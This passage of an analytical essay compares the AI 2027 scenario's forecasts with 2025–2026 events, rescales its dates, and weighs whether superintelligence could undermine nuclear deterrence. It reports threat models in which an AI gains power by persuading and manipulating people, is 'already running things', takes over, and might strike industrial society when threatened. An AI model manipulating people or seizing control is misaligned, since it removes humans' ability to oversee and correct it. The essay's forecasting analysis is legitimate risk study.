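In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project also compared the scenario with events. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the team expected scores to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best system reached only 74.5. Overall, the team estimated progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, it had raised that estimate to 70 to 90 percent.

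These scores cover almost nothing military. The closest they come is a judgement that AI had become very useful to human hackers, though it was unclear how well AI could hack alone. A good score on revenue or bug fixing makes the scenario's dates for AI research more credible, but nobody has yet been able to test its claims about undersea drones.

The AI Futures Project gives a formula in a footnote for converting dates to 75 percent of the scenario's pace. It takes the time between the scenario's release in April 2025 and an event, divides it by 0.75, and adds the result to April 2025. The start of 2027 then becomes about August 2027. The team used the formula only for the automated coder, but the table below applies it to later events, at 75 percent and at the 60 percent that Kokotajlo also considered. One column moves every date five months earlier to match the November estimate.

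These dates are arithmetic, not the authors' forecasts.

| Event | AI 2027 | Five months early | 75 percent pace | 60 percent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials ask whether AI undermines deterrence | August 2027 | March 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| Superintelligence, race ending | December 2027 | July 2027 | October 2028 | September 2029 |
| Treaty, slowdown ending | July 2028 | February 2028 | August 2029 | September 2030 |
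| New interceptors, race ending | 2029 | August 2028 to July 2029 | April 2030 to July 2031 | July 2031 to February 2033 |
| AI takeover, race ending | Mid-2030 | Early 2030 | Spring 2032 | Start of 2034 |

The columns differ by years, although Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the underlying estimates within three months of each other. A nuclear force plan based on one column would have needed redoing before the end of the year. In August, AI's contribution to research speed was among the measures furthest behind the scenario. By November, METR's report had persuaded the group that it was ahead.

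Stretching every date by the same proportion also assumes that slower AI progress slows everything else equally, but a rocket factory doesn't take longer to build because coding assistants improved slowly in 2025. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, superintelligence arrives about eleven months late. If the physical work after that took as long as it does in the scenario, the new interceptors would also be about eleven months late, arriving between late 2029 and late 2030. The first set would arrive several months earlier than the formula suggests.

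The physical work could also take much longer than the story allows. A reader raised this on Astral Codex Ten, noting that AI 2027 has computing power growing only 2.25 times a year while robots and weapons multiply much faster. Nobody replied for a few days. Then another reader answered that chip factories depend on tacit knowledge and slow experiments, which more intelligence can't replace. The questioner agreed and asked why the same obstacles would "magically disappear" for weapons and robots in 2028.

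The second reader offered the Manhattan Project as a counterexample, because its scientists increased the output of enriched uranium by a factor of thousands within a few years. It is a fair example of talent speeding up production, but it took years even with tens of thousands of workers, and the engineers did not have to build an interceptor that could tell warheads from an enemy's secret decoys. The comparison is better evidence that a weapons programme can move fast than that it can finish in a few months.

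### China's time to respond

In the August update, the AI Futures Project also checked its prediction that in mid-2026 China's leaders would merge the country's AI projects and direct most new chips to one enormous site. The team thought it would probably have heard if this had happened. It concluded that "China Wakes Up" had not yet come true, though it expected some awakening in China, as elsewhere. It added that its members aren't experts on China.

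If superintelligence also arrives early, a Chinese government that began to prepare in early 2027 might have a year or less before a rival had it, instead of the year and a half in AI 2027. That is still enough time to disperse missile trucks or delegate launch authority, but not to design a quieter submarine.

The American lead matters at least as much. The team still thinks China is about six months behind, and cites an analysis that puts the gap at about seven. The faster of the two schedules worked out earlier allows 25 months from superintelligence to a disarming strike, more than three times as long as that lead. The lead could grow if the American company automated its research first. But in November Lifland and colleagues warned that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Running a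 stolen model would still take chips, and the team thinks China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power.

The newest forecast predicts superintelligence sooner, but that doesn't make an American disarming strike on China proportionately more likely. A country whose rival can copy its best AI may never have the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner's argument requires. Lifland and his colleagues respond to the risk of theft differently, by calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

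### Persuasion before force

The authors' comments on how an AI would gain power bear more directly on deterrence. In the Astral Codex Ten session, someone asked about data centres that robots could build and repair without people. A team member replied that these would probably come after the point of no return. In the scenario, the AI gains a strong position through persuasion and politics, then has people help build the first robots. The AI is "already running things" by the time robots can build new data centres.

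According to this explanation, the AI in AI 2027's race ending already has power when the factories start producing its robots and interceptors. The undersea drones therefore matter less to the plot, though the explanation does not establish whether they would work.

Lifland's worries in November 2026 fit this reading. Mowshowitz quotes him as fearing that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Nobody could build and position thousands of undersea drones in that time, so if he is right, humanity would have to lose control some other way. But "control" is vague here. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. In this remark, Lifland restates his concern about takeover with an earlier date and doesn't mention nuclear forces.

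In the same session, an answer apparently written by a team member urges European voters to make their governments realize that "they will all be American vassal states in a few years" unless they act. The writer thinks this is what happens if things go really well, and considers literal death more likely. Britain and France both have nuclear-armed submarines, so the prediction implies that a nuclear arsenal won't preserve a country's independence.

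This comment comes closest in the session to Aschenbrenner's conclusion, but it doesn't include his mechanism. A country can become a vassal and still keep its missiles, and the writer doesn't say whether the French submarines would still be safe.

Another questioner assumed that if America reached superintelligence first, it would have "unlimited coercive power" over the rest of the world forever, and asked whether other countries might band together to stop it. A team member replied that something similar happens in a small but noticeable fraction of the team's tabletop exercises. The team member neither challenged nor endorsed the assumption about coercive power, but the reply shows that the team takes seriously the possibility of a coalition, which Aschenbrenner's two-country contest leaves out. Countries acting together before America's lead became decisive could use trade and chip-making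 equipment as leverage, and would still have their nuclear weapons.

Larsen was more pessimistic about popular resistance. When a reader asked whether people might panic and turn against AI, he answered that very few people could stop the AI companies, and that those few would probably try to gain power over the AI instead. He thought there would be little time, and perhaps none, between serious turmoil and the point of no return. If so, a nuclear power would have to make any threat early, before it had clear evidence that it was in danger.

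One participant in the discussion, not identified as a member of the team, suggested that nuclear weapons could make matters worse. If people threatened to bomb an AI's factories unless it protected the environment, the AI might decide to destroy industrial society rather than live with the threat. The threat would then provoke an attack instead of deterring one. This is most plausible where the AI can strike without warning, as in the race ending, because an AI that expected retaliation would have a reason to bargain.

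In October 2025 the AI Futures Project published another fictional scenario, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. Its premise is that the head of an AI company is well placed to seize power. Nuclear weapons would offer little protection against a takeover from inside a country, as with the coup in the slowdown ending.

### Hedges about the whole story

When Kokotajlo and Lifland shared AI 2027 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the announcement described the team as "highly uncertain" and expressed hope that the story would "rhyme with reality". These caveats don't mention the nuclear passages, but they apply to the whole scenario, including what it says about revenue and submarines.

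On AXRP in August 2026, Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. He acknowledged that vaguer statements are more likely to come true, but he thinks specific hypotheses are valuable even when they are unlikely. By that reasoning, showing that the undersea drones wouldn't work would count only slightly against the team's broader expectation that superintelligence would produce powerful new weapons.

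None of this is a retraction. The grading of the 2025 predictions and the August update cover coding, revenue, computing power and the speed of research, so it is unsurprising that they don't mention nuclear weapons. To retract the idea in the drone footnote, Kokotajlo or Lifland would have to write something like "we no longer think AI could find the submarines".

### Aschenbrenner's forecast in 2026

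The AI Futures Project's newest dates are close to Aschenbrenner's. In June 2024 he expected AI to be able to do an AI researcher's job in 2027, and Lifland and his colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher that year. If their forecast is correct, Aschenbrenner will have been right early about something many experts doubted, and his argument that AI would soon take over AI research will look much stronger.

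His claim about nuclear weapons would gain far less support, because it depends on much more than automated AI research. The forecasters' success with one claim is only weak evidence of their judgement on a subject this different. They can extrapolate coding speed from a past trend, but they have no series of past attempts to disarm nuclear powers to work from.

Only Aschenbrenner's own later statements about submarines, missiles or command systems could show whether he still thinks a war against a nuclear power would be "no contest". Other people's forecasts can't. His long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dates from June 2024, the same month as the essays, so it belongs with the original claim even where it adds detail. Sources to check for Kokotajlo's views include his 2025 interviews with Patel and the columnist Ross Douthat, and his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30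 September 2026, which the AI Futures Project has published.
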